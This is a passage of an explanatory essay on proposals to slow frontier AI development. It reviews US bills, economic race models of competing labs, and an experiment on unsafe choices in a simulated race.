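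Some critics think the proposals are much too weak. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant developer took part. Amodei calls a pause undesirable partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but that reason wouldn't apply if those states joined the pause. Amodei also believes that AI can be built safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation for this belief.

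### The state of federal bills

Amodei describes his five principles as an early outline of possible legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports on a much stricter bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Casar responded to Amodei's essay by arguing that it isn't enough to slow the development of AI that people can't control.

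Other bills would support a slowdown without requiring one. The antitrust exemption proposed by Senators Banks and Schiff covers only sharing information about certain threats, so it wouldn't clearly allow labs to agree on a speed. Amodei also backs three measures on chips and exports. Mowshowitz lists them as the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills and connects them with the annual defence bill. They are meant to preserve the American lead, which would mean American labs lose less by slowing down.

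A mandatory speed limit would also need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and the White House accord that AI companies signed that month contains no speed limits or penalties.

### Safety as a cost in the race

Economists have studied how competing developers might behave if no law restrains them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses once how careful to be, and more care slows it down. The winning team's level of care determines the risk for everyone.

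A team far ahead can be careful and still win, but when two teams are nearly level, each has a strong reason to skimp on safety. The danger tends to grow with the number of teams and with the hostility between them, since a hostile team thinks a rival's victory is almost as bad as a disaster. It also tends to grow when teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that learns its lead is narrow may decide that taking much care would lose it the race.

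This result seems to count against OpenAI's decision to publish its scores. But the teams in the model choose only once and can't respond to what others do later. Real labs can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, so information about rivals could be much more useful in encouraging restraint.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh allow for such responses in a model of two firms that can each set any speed from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1) and change it at any moment. The safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. If the more capable firm is a distance *D* above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. There is no risk at or below the threshold.

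During a joint pause, safety catches up after D / *g* units of time. If *g* is one half (an invented figure), a six-week pause makes up for only three weeks of full-speed progress above the threshold. Models that are already too capable remain dangerous during the pause until safety has caught up.

A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at rate β, and α is larger than β. Both firms therefore earn more if they advance together. Suppose they start level at the threshold, that *r* is the rate at which they discount future profits, and that racing carries a constant yearly risk λ. Measured in years of current profit, the future is then worth

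1 / (r − g(α − β)) if both keep pace with safety, and

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) if both race.

If *r* is 15%, *g* is one half, and α − β is 10% a year, pacing is worth ten years of current profit. Racing would be worth 20 years if it were safe, but only ten at a yearly risk of 5%, and less at higher risks. So in this example two entirely selfish firms should prefer pacing together once racing's yearly risk exceeds 5%.

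Preferring a joint slowdown doesn't guarantee that either firm will stick to it, because each may gain by pulling ahead. In the model, pacing survives partly because a firm that falls behind races until it catches up, so a lead is only temporary. Whether that is enough depends on the risk:

- At low risk, racing is stable, and permanent pacing from level positions at the threshold is not.
- At intermediate risk, both are stable. Each firm races if it expects the other to race, and paces if it expects the other to pace.
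- At high risk, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not.

Public commitments should therefore matter most at intermediate risk. If the firms are racing only because each expects the other to race, a believable agreement could move them to pacing, and neither would then want to break it. At low risk, an agreement would need outside enforcement. Nobody knows which case describes the real AI industry. Firms also act on their own estimates of the risk, so two firms that underestimate it may race when the true risk should make them stop.

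In the model, faster safety progress and more patient firms both make pacing easier to sustain, but racing can remain stable even if safety advances almost as fast as a firm at full speed. Safety research favours pacing if it raises the threshold more quickly, but favours racing if it only makes being above the threshold less dangerous. Safety gains similarly encouraged more speed in the risk compensation models.

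Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before a firm's internal capabilities become visible, earn money and create risk. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, so it has more to gain from breaking an agreement. In this model, information about rivals reduces the danger. The result supports measures such as published perplexity scores and embedded evaluators, as long as they cover models that customers can't yet use. METR's findings at Anthropic show that the problem is real.

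### Three causes of racing

Economist Li Gan's model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* tries to measure why labs race. It covers a "takeoff" period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses top human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research, and has three reasons to choose a large one:

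- It values money sooner more than money later.
- It counts only its own share of the extra risk that its speed creates, while all the labs would suffer from a catastrophe.
- By finishing earlier, it improves its chance of winning a commercial prize at its rivals' expense.

In the main scenario, three competing labs each spend half of their computing power on capability research. They complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise the labs' combined payoff, the takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%. Requiring the labs to devote a quarter of their computing power to safety, without limiting their speed, would lower the chance from 75% to only 53.6%.

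Waiting helps because safety knowledge builds up over time. For a given level of capability and speed of progress, the monthly risk is proportional to e^(−S), where *S* is the amount of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the assumed rate adds 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the risk to about 36% of what it would have been. Waiting also leaves dangerous models in use for longer, but in the calibration the extra knowledge matters more.

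Competition for the prize seems to be the main cause of racing. Removing that competition alone would close more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule in one scenario, and 69% in a second scenario where racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe. These figures depend on the order in which the causes are considered, because the causes strengthen each other. Averaged over both possible orders, competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the gap in the first scenario and 44% in the second.

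These percentages are less certain than they look. In the model, impatience and shared risk alone can't explain spending half of computing power on research, so the prize has to account for the rest. But a lab that thought the danger was small would behave in much the same way. The 18 months and the 75% risk are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured either.

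The 69-month takeoff would also require an extreme slowdown. The paper assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so halving the research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff only from 18 to about 22 months. By the same formula, a 69-month takeoff would require a constant share of about 0.06%, which would nearly stop capability research at the start. The real proposals, such as a six-week delay or a 90-day wait, are far milder and are unlikely to provide most of the benefit of the common rule.

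One lab's restraint has a limited effect because its rivals only partly match it. This agrees with Anthropic's view that voluntary measures aren't enough. It also fits Zarkesh's complaint that a lab can hardly lead its rivals if it treats them as opponents, though the model doesn't include trust.

### Publishing capability findings and safety findings

The paper's most surprising result is that competing labs would slow down to the same pace as under the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead and win the prize by moving faster. Each lab's research would also advance everyone's models, so the lab would bear all of the extra risk that its research created.

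The labs currently do close to the opposite. Anthropic, for example, withholds such findings partly to avoid speeding up the field. In practice, companies would publish late and hold some findings back, and foreign rivals could use whatever the companies released. Partial openness might therefore speed up trailing developers without removing the leader's advantage. OpenAI's perplexity scores reveal its progress but not its methods, so publishing them doesn't have the effect that full publication has in the model.

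Publishing alignment research can lower the risk considerably without a slowdown, because it can make every lab's models safer. But it doesn't slow the labs down, since they still benefit from finishing first, and they may cancel part of the safety gain by going faster.

### What people did in a race experiment

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants played a simplified race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised a player's own chance of a setback if that player won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each additional round had a 20% chance of being the last.

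The experiment tested whether a higher maximum risk makes people more careful. It found no significant difference in unsafe choices between the 60% and 90% groups. Participants' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after an opponent's unsafe choice. For example, this would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

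The effect of falling behind was weaker. After both players had chosen safely, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34%, enough to move a 50% chance to 57%. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the analysis left out first-round choices (p = 0.113). The title's claim that falling behind "drives" unsafe development is therefore too strong, especially since the researchers had not planned this test in advance.

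Players' responses to their opponents are more relevant to the AI proposals. If labs behave similarly, one lab's visible restraint or recklessness could encourage the same in another. But an unsafe choice in the experiment threatened only the player who made it. People might act differently if their choices could also harm their opponent and everyone else.

### How safety knowledge spreads in the models

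None of this research examines whether one developer will adopt another's safety technique. Each model makes that question disappear by assuming something simple about safety:

| Work | Assumption about safety | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Each team chooses its own level of care, and no techniques spread between teams | Safety always costs speed, so a close race is dangerous |
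| Fudenberg and Koh | One threshold rises at a steady rate and applies equally to both firms | Any pause gives safety time to catch up, and a trailing firm adds no risk |
| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | In the calibration, safety effort is fixed and knowledge grows steadily with time | Slower research means more safety knowledge at every level of capability |
| The race experiment | Players can only avoid risk, and have no safety research to do or share | Players can't make fast development safer, so they must choose between speed and safety |

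The assumption of steady progress matters a lot for Anthropic's strategy. If the best safety research needs frontier models, a long pause could slow safety research as well as capability research, and the benefits of waiting would be smaller than the race models predict. If researchers can still learn a lot from existing AI models, a pause would slow their work much less. The benefits might exceed the race models' predictions if staff and computing power moved to safety work. Anthropic says its staff are making that move.

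The assumption that everyone benefits equally is harder to defend. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the more capable firm creates risk, so a careless firm in second place does no harm. A real firm in that position might ignore a published technique and build a less capable but more dangerous system. A fixed delay would give it more time to adopt the technique but no reason to do so. A limit of the kind OpenAI proposes could give it a reason, because a developer could cross the limit only after showing that it can monitor its own models.
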